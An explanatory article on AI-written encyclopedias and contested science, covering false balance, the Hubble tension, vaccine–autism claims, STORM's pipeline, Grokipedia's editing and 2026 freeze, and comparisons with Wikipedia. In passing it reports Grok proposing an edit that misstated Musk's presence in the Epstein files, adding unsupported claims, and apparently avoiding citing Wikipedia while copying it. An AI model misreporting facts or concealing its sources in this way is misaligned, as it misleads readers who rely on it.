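# AI-Written Encyclopedias and Textbooks on Contested Scientific Questions

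## How reference works handle scientific disagreement, and how AI writes them

A reference work is a text that people consult for an established account of a subject, such as an encyclopedia, a textbook or a handbook. Until recently people wrote nearly all of them, but now large language models (LLMs), AI systems that developers train first to continue text and then to follow instructions, write them too. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025, consists of LLM-written articles, and other systems produce summaries and school lessons on request. Most of the content in such texts is uncontroversial. On a contested scientific question, meaning one on which qualified researchers who know the evidence still disagree, the writer also has to report the disagreement without hiding or exaggerating it.

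A research paper argues for a result under its authors' names, and readers in the field know to look for rival papers. A chatbot answers one person, who can question it further and may get a different answer by rewording the question. An encyclopedia gives everyone the same account of a topic, in an impersonal voice that gives little sign of whose judgment it reflects. (Textbooks do name their authors and compete with one another, but a student usually has only one.) Teachers, journalists, search engines and companies that collect text to train new LLMs then reuse the encyclopedia's account. A one-sided sentence about a dispute therefore spreads further from an encyclopedia than from a paper, and readers see fewer signs that they should question it.

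### Four kinds of disagreement

In an expert dispute, researchers who know the evidence draw different conclusions from it, and a good article sets out their positions and what divides them. Settled science that is publicly disputed can look similar in a web search, but the specialists agree and the opposition comes from politicians, campaigners or part of the public. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, recommends that journalists distinguish genuine scientific debate from a clash between evidence and political claims. Its example is the US president's September 2025 warning about the painkiller. Some news coverage presented the warning and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

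Other disagreements concern values. Whether schools should require vaccination depends partly on how people weigh parental choice against the protection of other children, which clinical trials cannot settle. Finally, some questions lack evidence. Nobody yet knows how a drug approved last year affects people after thirty years, and an article that called experts "divided" on it would imply that they hold opinions they have no grounds for. A single topic, such as vaccination, can involve several of these situations at once, so a writer has to classify each claim separately.

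### False consensus and false balance

False consensus means presenting a live expert dispute as settled. False balance means presenting a settled matter, or a fringe view, as an even dispute. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* quotes a definition of false balance as presenting two sides "as more equal than is justified by the evidence". It applies the term to the backers of a proposed coal mine in Cumbria, who argued that the mine could have a neutral or even positive effect on the climate. The backers were arguably using false balance as a strategy, but according to *A dangerous balancing act*, it more often comes from an honest effort to avoid bias.

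A reference work can give fringe views too much space or leave out serious dissent. Correcting one error can cause the other, because both depend on how readily a writer includes positions that most specialists reject. Suppose an editor responds to complaints about climate denial by telling writers to state only the majority view. The climate article improves, but articles on questions where a quarter of specialists dissent now omit that dissent. If the editor then tells writers always to include the other side, the dissent returns, but so does the climate denial. Human writers will apply such instructions unevenly, whereas an AI system can apply them to every article it writes.

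The alternative to a blanket rule is to estimate how much support each position has on each topic. Wikipedia's neutrality rules call this "due weight", which means giving each position space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. Journalism has a similar practice called weight-of-evidence reporting. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* describes it as finding out where most of the evidence and expert thought lies and reporting that, without overstating weak positions or ignoring contrasting ones.

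Readers can misjudge expert agreement even when they see how many experts take each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave participants a table of these numbers, using data from real panels of film critics and economists. Some saw only the table, while others also read one comment from each side and knew how Koehler had chosen the comments. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between questions with strong expert agreement and questions without it. On the high-agreement questions, they were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Northwestern University (2022) reported that when its researchers emphasized the expert consensus on climate change, participants gave less weight to people who deny it. Stating the consensus seems to help, but quoting one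 comment from each side can still make it harder for readers to recognize.

### A live dispute: the Hubble tension

The Hubble constant is the rate at which the universe expands today. Astronomers give it in kilometers per second per megaparsec (about 3.26 million light-years). If its value is 70, a galaxy one megaparsec away recedes at about 70 kilometers per second, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes at about 140.

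Astronomers can determine the Hubble constant in two broad ways. They can measure distances and speeds in the late universe, traditionally with a "distance ladder" that uses nearby stars to calibrate the brightness of exploding stars farther off. Or they can study the early universe, chiefly through its leftover radiation, the cosmic microwave background, and calculate what the standard cosmological model predicts for today. The two methods give different results. *Time-Delay Cosmography и Hubble Tension — 2* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, puts the values from observed objects at around 72 to 74 and those from the background radiation at 67 to 68.

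This gap is the Hubble tension. *The Local Distance Network* (2025), a community report on the late-universe measurements, says that the gap is a decade old, is too large to be a statistical fluctuation and has persisted through extensive scrutiny of data and methods. In October 2026, Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues added a measurement in *TDCOSMO 2026* that does not use the distance ladder. They studied 11 quasars, very bright and distant galactic cores, whose light splits into several images as it passes a massive galaxy. The images flicker at different times, and the distances can be calculated from the delays. The result was 71.1, with an uncertainty of a little over 2 either way. That range reaches past 73, and Birrer and colleagues write that their precision cannot yet settle the debate by itself, so a writer who presented 71 as a compromise that ends the argument would be wrong.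 When they combined their figure with other late-universe methods, still without the ladder, the result differed from the early-universe prediction by 2.7 standard deviations.

Physicists also disagree about the cause. In the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), a small poll at a conference, 38% blamed systematic errors in the supernova data, and four respondents (6%) chose early dark energy, a hypothetical ingredient that would have sped up expansion in the young universe. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), with 1,675 respondents, 22.1% chose early dark energy, 16.7% chose supernova errors, and 24.4% had no opinion. An encyclopedia trying to give each explanation its due weight would weight them differently depending on which poll it used. New proposals also keep appearing. In December, Aarhus Cosmology's *The H0 Advent Calendar* (2026) set out to test 24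 proposals against the standard model, one a day until Christmas Eve.

A fair summary for a general reader might be: "Most measurements of the late universe put the Hubble constant near 73 kilometers per second per megaparsec. The standard cosmological model, fitted to data from the early universe, predicts about 67. Cosmologists have not agreed on whether undetected errors or missing physics explains the gap."

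The following sentence on the same subject presents a false consensus: "The universe expands at 67 kilometers per second per megaparsec, and the higher values reported from supernovae are the result of measurement errors." Many physicists do suspect measurement errors, so the claim is easy to source and the false consensus is hard to spot.

This sentence is an example of false balance: "Scientists are split over the Hubble tension, with some blaming errors or new physics and others concluding that the universe does not expand at all." Scientists do disagree about the size and cause of the tension, but the sentence presents a view that almost no cosmologists hold as one side of that disagreement.

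### A settled question: vaccines and autism

The claim that vaccines cause autism goes back to a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield, who studied 12 children. *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms* recounts how the journalist Brian Deer showed that Wakefield had misrepresented the findings and had taken money from a lawyer who was suing vaccine makers. The journal retracted the paper in 2010.

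Much larger studies have tested the idea since. *The 2025 United States Measles Crisis* cites a pooled analysis of more than 1.2 million children that found no association between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. It also cites a Danish study of 657,461 births in which vaccinated children had a slightly lower rate of autism (a hazard ratio of 0.93), though the difference was within the margin of error. In November 2025 a World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies from the preceding 15 years and again found no causal link, according to *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* in CIDRAP News, which is published by an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota.

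Public doubt about vaccines and autism persists, and since November 2025 the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has been an official source of it. The site had stated that studies show no link, but the agency replaced this with the claim that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", as CIDRAP News reported in *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The agency's former chief medical officer said its scientists had no part in the change. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", remained with an asterisk, and a note below said it had been kept because of an agreement with a senator, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The CDC revised the page again in July 2026, but Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to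 Agency's Autism Statement*, found that it still described the claim of no link as not evidence-based. By August, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had produced no evidence of a link, CBS News reported in *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*.

An encyclopedia should cover all this, including the CDC's reversal. The article should present the reversal as a fact about politics and public belief, alongside a plain statement that vaccines do not cause autism. Presenting it as scientific evidence would create false balance, even though the source is a government agency.

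### How an LLM produces an article

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how software can write an encyclopedia article. The system, STORM, was developed at Stanford University and needs only a topic to start. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from documents fetched for the task as well as from what it learned in training. The team ran STORM on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so its sequence of steps is now more useful than its scores. The team did not track minority positions through the system, so any account of where it might drop one or give it more prominence is mostly an inference from the design.

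The first stage is training, which STORM's builders took as given because they used existing models. An LLM tends to learn common statements better than rare ones, but how often a statement appears in print is an uncertain guide to expert opinion. The *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* raises the possibility that papers on the Hubble tension discuss new physics more than measurement error, even though the survey's respondents favored measurement error as the explanation. This would not be surprising, since a new kind of energy gives theorists more to write about than a probable calibration mistake does. A model that weighted the explanations by the number of papers on each would then overstate expert support for new physics.

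Someone then chooses the topic, which also determines the title. In STORM, a person supplies the topic. The title "The vaccine–autism controversy" presupposes a controversy, unlike "Causes of autism", and every later search starts from the words chosen here.

STORM next prompts the LLM for related topics, collects the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles, and has the LLM derive five perspectives from them, plus a sixth that covers basic facts. For an article on the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics, one perspective might be an event planner's, with questions about transport and budget. These perspectives reflect interests rather than positions in a dispute, so STORM could research the Hubble constant from five of them without looking into the case for measurement error.

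For each perspective the LLM then plays two parts, a writer who asks questions and an expert who answers, for at most five rounds. In the expert's part it:

- breaks the question into search queries and runs them on a web search engine;
- discards results that fail a rule-based filter modeled on Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources;
- composes an answer from what is left.

STORM gathered about 100 different sources per article, compared with 54 without the perspectives and 40 without the conversations. More sources should help a minority position if the search engine ranks it high enough. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that write research overviews, ran STORM with three perspectives, three rounds and the top 15 results for each query, so a view that first appeared in the sixteenth result would be missed unless another query found it. The filter can also admit too much,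 since a rule that trusts publishers without examining individual statements would accept the CDC's autism page. When the documents conflict, the LLM can reduce them to one answer that hides the disagreement before it starts drafting the article.

A position is probably easiest to lose at the outline stage. The LLM drafts the outline from memory, given only the topic, and then revises it using the conversations. STORM then selects documents for each section by how close they are in meaning to the section's headings. If no heading fits a position, its sources can be collected but never used in the article. A heading such as "Controversy", by contrast, draws in whatever dissent the search found and gives it a section.

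The LLM drafts the sections in parallel, with citations, then deletes repetition from the joined text and writes a summary for the top. It may treat a caveat that recurs in several sections as repetition and delete it, and the summary may have room for only one sentence on a dispute. Wikipedia editors who reviewed STORM's output also found links between separate facts that no source supported. Such a link could tie a discredited finding to a current debate.

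Shao and colleagues tested the citations by having a second model judge whether the cited passages supported each sentence. The model found about 85% of sentences supported. Most failures came from faulty inference or loose paraphrase, and few were outright inventions. Because the sentences were judged separately, an article could give half its length to a fringe view and still pass, as long as each sentence accurately reported a real source.

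As a last step, the LLM would reread the draft for errors and lopsided coverage. STORM had no such step, though its builders called for a stage that sifts the content and for searches that cover viewpoints better. Even then, a model reviewing its own draft may judge proportion the same way it did when writing.

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM's articles on 20 topics with those of a simpler retrieval system. They preferred STORM's in 26 of 40 judgments, and all ten agreed that STORM would help them prepare an article. Seven also found its articles "emotional" or "unneutral", which Shao and colleagues attribute to bias and tone carried over from web sources. This complaint is evidence that a slant in the sources can persist through every step of STORM's process. It doesn't show how often a minority position does, because the topics came from Wikipedia's most heavily edited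 pages, not from a list of scientific disputes.

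## The AI-written encyclopedias so far: how they are made, corrected and reused

STORM drafts an article when a person asks for one. On Grokipedia, the LLM that writes the articles also proposes changes to them and accepts or rejects the changes that readers propose. No other encyclopedia of its size has so little human editing, so its record is the obvious place to study how such a project works in practice. But most of the published examples concern people and politics, and few concern scientific disputes.

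### Grokipedia's launch and growth

At a conference in September 2025, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, suggested to Elon Musk that xAI publish the knowledge base behind its chatbot, Grok. Musk had already accused Wikipedia of liberal bias and called it "Wokepedia". Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies online influence, explained on a Lawfare podcast that many AI models train on Wikipedia or retrieve text from it. Whoever supplies the encyclopedia can therefore affect chatbots' answers, which gave Musk a commercial reason to care about Wikipedia as well.

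xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, launched the site on October 27, 2025. Fortune (2025) put the number of articles the next day at 885,279. Four days after the launch Musk described how his team had made them: it told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", using whatever else was public on the internet. Some of the resulting articles match Wikipedia's almost word for word and carry a notice of its Creative Commons license, which permits copying. Grok rewrote others from scratch. The articles without that notice were 3.2 times as likely as Wikipedia's versions to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025).

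Many articles carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok". The fact-checking site PolitiFact reviewed some of them in November 2025 and found that text that differed from Wikipedia's often had no citation, had one that didn't support it, or was misleading or opinionated. The article on the Canadian singer Feist, for instance, was a copy of Wikipedia's with one added line, which said her father died in May 2021 and cited an article from 2017.

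The site grew quickly, to more than 5.6 million articles by early 2026 and more than six million by August, according to DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026). English Wikipedia, which volunteers have been writing since 2001, has about seven million.

### What a reader who finds an error can do

Wikipedia readers can usually correct an article directly. If another editor undoes the change, the two can argue about it on the article's discussion page, and both the edit history and the argument stay public. *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025) contrasts this with Grokipedia, where Grok accepts or rejects suggestions by criteria that users cannot see.

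To suggest a correction on Grokipedia, a reader has to log in, highlight the faulty passage and describe the change in a form. The suggestion then appears in the article's public log as "in review". Grok marks it "approved" or "rejected", and an approved suggestion should later become "implemented". In the first months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, according to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which collected the site's edit records from October 2025 through January 2026.

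Grok's own proposals rose sharply in December and soon made up more than three-quarters of all suggestions, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported in *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Many of them seem to have come from trending topics or the day's news on X, Musk's social network. Grok also decided whether to accept its own proposals, and it accepted about two-thirds of them, compared with 70% of those from people.

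Grok rejects many of its own proposed edits. In one case it proposed adding to the article on the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the addition as a minor personal conflict that would distract from more notable events, as a human editor might well have done. In another case it proposed adding to Musk's article that he had never appeared in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although he appeared several times in a new batch that the US government had released the day before. The acceptance rates can't show which case is more typical, and nobody has checked a sample of the decisions against the facts.

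The correction form works better for factual errors than for problems of balance. A reader can highlight a sentence with a wrong date, and Grok can look the date up. A reader who thinks a fringe theory gets too much space has no single sentence to highlight, and Grok, which set the article's proportions, would judge the complaint. On Wikipedia, the same reader could start a discussion about the whole article and bring in other editors.

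A few people also made a large share of the human suggestions. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 users had made 42.6% of the suggestions in their sample, nearly 40,000 in all, and that the busiest had submitted more than 8,000 corrections on 4,000 pages. More than half of contributors had made just one. The Tow Center's records contain real corrections along with spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles politically. Anyone who learned which arguments lead Grok to accept a suggestion could use them across thousands of pages.

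### The freeze of 2026

Grokipedia's articles appear to have undergone a mass rewrite on March 14, 2026. Each reader's suggestion is linked to a specific passage, and the link broke when the passage changed. The software then relabeled many accepted suggestions as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". During the launch week, readers made ten successful suggestions on the article about the actress Prunella Scales. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes. Anyone who used the public log to study how Grok makes decisions would now get the wrong answer. A separate page that listed edits as they happened had stopped working by early March.

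In late April the decisions on suggested edits stopped. DiResta and the Stanford University research scientist Robertson became suspicious when they saw suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted an easy correction, pointing out that the article on SpaceX didn't mention the company's first sale of shares to the public on June 12. That suggestion stalled too, as did identical ones from other users.

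DiResta and Robertson then looked at the whole site. Grokipedia doesn't publish a ranking of its articles, but searching for a word brings up the most-viewed titles containing it. They searched for the 10,000 most common words in the site's titles and obtained more than 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had suggested edits, 225,496 in total. None of the suggestions had an approval or rejection dated within the previous three months, and 13,002 were still in review. On the ChatGPT article, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on April 24 and none since.

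Readers were sending in only about 216 suggestions a week by then, or some 3,000 since the halt. Most of the 13,002 were therefore probably waiting already when decisions stopped, which would mean the trouble started earlier. Grok's own proposals had in fact tapered off between March and mid-April. A flood of junk seems an unlikely cause, since 97% of suggestions carried a tag for factual updates and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those. (The tag describes the type of change, though, and a false update could carry it too.)

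To check whether articles were still changing without being logged, DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24. None of the main text had changed. The sample is small for an encyclopedia of six million pages, but together with the stalled suggestions it is strong evidence that the whole encyclopedia had frozen. DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had given up on the project. Some regular contributors had meanwhile complained on Reddit and X, and one wrote that an xAI team member had acknowledged the problem but could not say when it would end.

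Updates to Grokipedia resumed in late September. Version 0.3 followed at the end of the month with a new logo, a redesigned home page and a new page for live edits, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026).

A reader in August had no easy way to know that an article was four months old. Printed encyclopedias were always out of date too, but they gave the year of publication in the front. An outdated biography might be missing an award, but in a scientific controversy, events can change what a fair summary looks like. For example, the CDC revised its page on vaccines and autism in July, and a frozen article could not have mentioned the revision until September at the earliest.

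### Other projects, by how much the machine decides

Automatic encyclopedia writing is older than LLMs. In the 2010s Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, created millions of short articles on the Swedish, Cebuano and Waray editions of Wikipedia, mostly about species and places. It inserted database entries into sentences Johansson had written in advance. A program like this doesn't assess evidence, so its articles repeat any errors in the database. If biologists disagree about whether two populations of beetle are one species or two, the article gives whichever answer is in the database.

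BaiduWiki, from the Chinese search company Baidu, uses AI to translate encyclopedia articles. The positions covered and the space given to each come from the original article. The translation can still change the meaning by turning "some evidence suggests" into "evidence shows", but its main effect is to bring one encyclopedia's treatment of a dispute to readers in other languages, who may mistake it for an independent account.

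WikiCrow leaves more of the work to the model. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, built it to write articles about human genes, thousands of which had only a stub or no article on Wikipedia. People choose the subject and general form of the article, and the system finds research papers, selects passages and writes a cited summary. FutureHouse reported in 2024 that expert reviewers found WikiCrow's statements better supported by their citations than those in Wikipedia articles on the same genes. This is the best evidence in favor of AI authorship from a scientific subject, but most of what a gene article contains, such as where the gene is active and what its protein does, is not in dispute.

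People chose Grokipedia's starting list and general instructions, and Grok does nearly everything else, including the corrections. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that it was nevertheless "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project", because Musk's company controls the model. People can therefore have a lot of influence over an encyclopedia that a machine mostly writes, through a few general instructions instead of thousands of separate edits.

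Halupedia's articles are made up on purpose. The project began as a way to pollute the data that companies use to train AI models. A human visitor can tell that the articles are a joke, but a program that collects text from the web may store them alongside real ones, with nothing in their format to distinguish them.

### Reuse by chatbots and search engines

Grokipedia has reached many people who have never visited it, because other AI systems use it as a source. In January 2026, journalists found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often cited it and that Perplexity and AI products from Google and Microsoft also used it, mainly for obscure or very specific questions. According to DiResta and Robertson, in a March analysis the search-data company Ahrefs counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million.

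Grokipedia can matter more to chatbot answers on obscure topics than the comparison with Wikipedia suggests. A chatbot asked about a famous topic draws on many sources. But on an obscure one, such as a dispute within a small specialty, a Grokipedia article may be one of very few pages that address the question in plain language, and it can then determine the whole answer.

Google Search briefly brought Grokipedia a large audience. SEO Engico, a search-marketing firm, estimated that the site got 19 clicks from Google Search in November 2025 and about 3.2 million a month by January. Its rankings dropped steeply in early February, and by the middle of the month Wikipedia ranked above it even in searches for "Grokipedia". Traffic later recovered, then fell sharply again between August and September. A change in how a search engine ranks pages can evidently limit an AI encyclopedia's reach more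 than corrections to its articles can.

It is uncertain how many people read Grokipedia directly. The traffic firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, while Grokipedia's own counter shows more than 83 million views since the launch for its article on Barack Obama alone. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the counter includes a great many automated visits, which would mean that much of the site's readership is software.

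AI-written text also reaches encyclopedias written by people, through the sources they cite. French Wikipedia has about 30,000 references to websites identified as largely AI-generated. English Wikipedia banned LLM-written article text in 2026, but the ban would not by itself prevent such references, because volunteers can still cite AI-generated pages in articles they write themselves.

### Circular sourcing

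Circular sourcing occurs when a claim seems confirmed because sources have copied it from one another. A reader who doubts a sentence in Wikipedia and finds the same sentence in Grokipedia has little more reason to believe it, because Grok may have copied it from Wikipedia.

Copying between encyclopedias can make readers too confident in a claim. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an encyclopedia is nine times as likely to print such a claim if it is true than if it is false. Finding the claim in one encyclopedia raises the probability that it is true to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If a second encyclopedia reached the same conclusion independently, the odds rise to 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%. If the second copied the first, the probability stays at 90%. A reader who mistakes the copy for an independent source will think the chance of error is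 about 1 in 80 when it is 1 in 10.

Grokipedia's format makes this mistake easy. Articles that Grok copied whole from Wikipedia carry a notice, but a rewritten article can draw heavily on Wikipedia without one. Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media found pages containing stray phrases such as "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", which look like fragments of the model's reasoning about its instructions. If Grok uses Wikipedia but avoids citing it, its articles will seem more independent of Wikipedia than they are.

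The claim can also return to where it started. Take the date that Grokipedia gave for the death of Feist's father. A chatbot could repeat it and cite Grokipedia. A website that publishes AI-written celebrity news could pick it up from the chatbot, and a Wikipedia editor could then add it to the original article with the website as the source. Grokipedia's unsupported line would now have Wikipedia behind it. Nobody has shown that this particular date made the trip, but chatbots do cite Grokipedia, and French Wikipedia's references show that editors do cite AI-generated sites. (Not all of those references are circular or wrong, as some of the sites may simply have rewritten accurate news stories.)

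Wikipedia's editors have ruled out Grokipedia as a source, partly because of this danger. Their rule stops direct citations, but a claim can still reach Wikipedia through two or three other sites, since the page an editor sees may not mention Grokipedia.

In a scientific dispute, the copied sentence may be a judgment about the state of the field. Suppose a Grokipedia article stated that most cosmologists now blame the Hubble tension on errors in supernova data, and a chatbot and two AI-written science sites repeated it. An LLM that searched the web for what cosmologists think would find four sources that agree, though nobody had asked any cosmologists. By the usual standards of due weight, the LLM could reasonably present the question as nearly settled. The error is also harder to trace than a wrong date, because there is no birth certificate or court record to check it against.

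Because of the freeze, mistakes could also keep spreading after Wikipedia's editors had fixed them. Nobody updated Grokipedia's copies of Wikipedia articles for about five months, and chatbots could still cite those copies during that time.

### The case for AI-written encyclopedias

Grokipedia's supporters see it as a corrective to what they regard as liberal dominance of online reference works. It could serve that purpose without being neutral. If Wikipedia's volunteers share certain blind spots, an encyclopedia with different ones could include material they miss, and a careful reader could compare the two. But the second encyclopedia would have to be well sourced, not just differently slanted, and Grokipedia's record on sourcing is poor. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports that 6% of its citations, some 2.6 million, go to sources that Wikipedia's editors have classed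 as deprecated or generally unreliable.

Another argument, made by Bill Adair in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), is that a machine can read more widely than volunteers have time to. Adair founded PolitiFact, teaches journalism at Duke University and is the subject of two Grokipedia articles. One merges him with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002, so he appears to have managed the Chicago White Sox before winning a Pulitzer Prize. In the other, which is about him, he counted 32 errors and classed only seven as outright inventions. He would have given a student a D for the article, which is 5,600 words long and explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times.

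Adair still thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia. He found that Grok was good at finding details from remote parts of the internet and that it added context Wikipedia often lacks. Wikipedia's article about him is 700 words long and has no errors, but he says it dwells on trivial events, neglects larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's article has a section on criticisms and controversies. Two biographies are a small sample, though Adair was better placed than almost anyone to check them. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who has become one of its critics, said his own Grokipedia article likewise contained both correct information missing from Wikipedia and made-up claims.

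*Grokked & Pilfered* (Smith, 2025) describes an early example of this reach. Ernie Smith runs Tedium, an independent site whose 1,247 posts often recover forgotten stories from old newspapers and early internet forums. Two days after Grokipedia's launch, he noticed that it was citing his archive heavily. He had mixed feelings, but human encyclopedia editors rarely use a small publisher's work so thoroughly.

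The ability to find obscure sources could be an advantage in a live scientific dispute. The best statement of a minority position may be in a conference paper or a specialist's blog that no volunteer has come across, and an LLM that found it could give dissenting researchers the space they deserve. On a settled question, the same search would turn up the best-written pages by people who deny the evidence. Obscure material is useful to an encyclopedia only if somebody judges how much weight it should have, and Adair's articles suggest that Grok is much better at finding such material than at weighing it.

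DiResta and Robertson also write that Grokipedia has many thorough, well-organized articles, and that an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover more people and events in more depth than existing ones, particularly if humans helped edit it. Adair would instead start with Wikipedia, having its overworked volunteers use AI to find what their articles lack.

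## Comparisons of Grokipedia with Wikipedia

Adair could check Grokipedia's articles about himself line by line because he already knew the facts. To examine more of the site, researchers have compared it with Wikipedia by computer, since the two encyclopedias share most of their article titles. These audits measure how far Grokipedia departs from Wikipedia in wording, sources and political slant. The comparison alone can't show which encyclopedia is right where they differ. Most of the audits of slant deal with politicians or political issues.

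### How much Grok rewrote

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech carried out the largest audit, *What did Elon change?* They downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the site, within days of the launch. They split each article and its Wikipedia counterpart into short overlapping passages and used a model to convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and a similarity score near 1 indicates that two passages are almost equivalent.

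The 56% of articles that carried Wikipedia's license notice had an average similarity of 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, although some of those are copies too. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India has no notice but repeats Wikipedia's opening word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

Triedman and Mantzarlis also examined 2,056 articles from Wikipedia's list of controversial topics. Of these, 93.1% lacked the notice, and their average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles. Because the average for all articles without the notice was 0.77, only slightly higher than 0.73, the lower similarity of the controversial articles is mainly due to Grok having rewritten nearly all of them.

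Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, modeled which of the copied articles Grok had changed. The best predictor was the number of references, but Grok also rewrote more of the articles whose editors had recently been undoing one another's changes. Articles on live scientific disputes may well have many references and recent reversals, which would make Grok more likely to rewrite them than ordinary science articles. In articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, they found that Grok mostly kept the same actors in the same relations to one another, but on some topics it changed the amount of praise and of language about conflict.

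Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, found Grokipedia versions of 17,790 of the 20,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles. They combined eight measures of similarity into one score, and the pairs fell into two groups, with 34% close to Wikipedia and 66% clearly different. The 66% is higher than the 44% of articles without a license notice in the Cornell audit, probably because Grok rewrote heavily edited articles more often. In the close group, the two encyclopedias' articles were similar in length and readability. In the other group, Grokipedia's articles were about 30% longer and much harder to read, at a level suited to the end of a university degree, compared with about the eleventh year of school for Wikipedia's.

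Similarity scores can miss small changes that matter a great deal in a scientific dispute. "Most cosmologists suspect measurement errors" and "some cosmologists suspect measurement errors" would probably have nearly identical embeddings, but they describe expert opinion differently. A high score is therefore good evidence of copying but weaker evidence that Grok kept the balance of the Wikipedia article.

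### The number and kind of citations

Triedman and Mantzarlis report that Grokipedia has nearly twice as many citations as Wikipedia's versions of the same articles. Mohammadi and Yasseri report that it has fewer references per 1,000 words, 20 to Wikipedia's 35. Both can be true because Grokipedia's articles are longer. For example, a 3,500-word Grokipedia article with 70 references has twice as many as a 1,000-word Wikipedia article with 35, but only 20 per 1,000 words.

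The results also depend on which articles are compared. The Cornell audit covered the whole site, including many subjects on which Wikipedia has a short article with few sources, so Grok could easily add some. Wikipedia's most-edited articles already have hundreds. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' versions of 1,000 of these articles, collected in September 2026, and found that Grokipedia had fewer citations even in total, with an average of 258 to Wikipedia's 337. Grokipedia's citations also came at a nearly constant rate of about 21 per 1,000 words, while Wikipedia's rate varied widely from article to article. Such an even rate suggests that Grok was not adding sources mainly where readers were likely to doubt a claim.

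Triedman and Mantzarlis judged the quality of sources using Wikipedia editors' ratings of 880 websites that the editors have often argued about. At least one blacklisted site was cited in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. On controversial topics, the figure for Grokipedia was 21.7%. The ninefold overall difference exaggerates how much more Grokipedia relies on bad sources, because its articles have twice as many citations and so more chances to include one. Blacklisted sites made up about 0.1% of all Grokipedia's citations, less than four times the share in Wikipedia.

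Grokipedia's more startling sources include the Nazi website Stormfront, which it cited 42 times, and conversations between X users and Grok, which it linked to 1,050 times. One sentence in the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cites Grok's own output, from a conversation that began with a user asking it to "dig up some dirt" on him.

The audits appear to conflict over academic sources. In the Cornell audit, 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. But Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and only 10% of Grokipedia's. The Cornell audit classified websites, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited works. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and many of those books are scholarly even though neither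 website is an academic publisher. Classifying the works is a better way to identify an article's sources, though the two audits also covered different articles almost a year apart.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues also give separate figures for 73 articles on science, technology, engineering and medicine, one of the few measurements in any audit that concern science. In the average article, academic works supplied 35% of Wikipedia's citations and 25% of Grokipedia's, while company publications supplied 11% and 19%. The company category doesn't separate sensible uses, such as citing a manufacturer's website for a phone's weight, from poor ones, such as citing it for whether a drug works. An LLM sorted all 594,000 or so citations into these categories, and a second LLM agreed with it on 82% of a sample. Where the two models disagreed, human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time.

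### Accuracy

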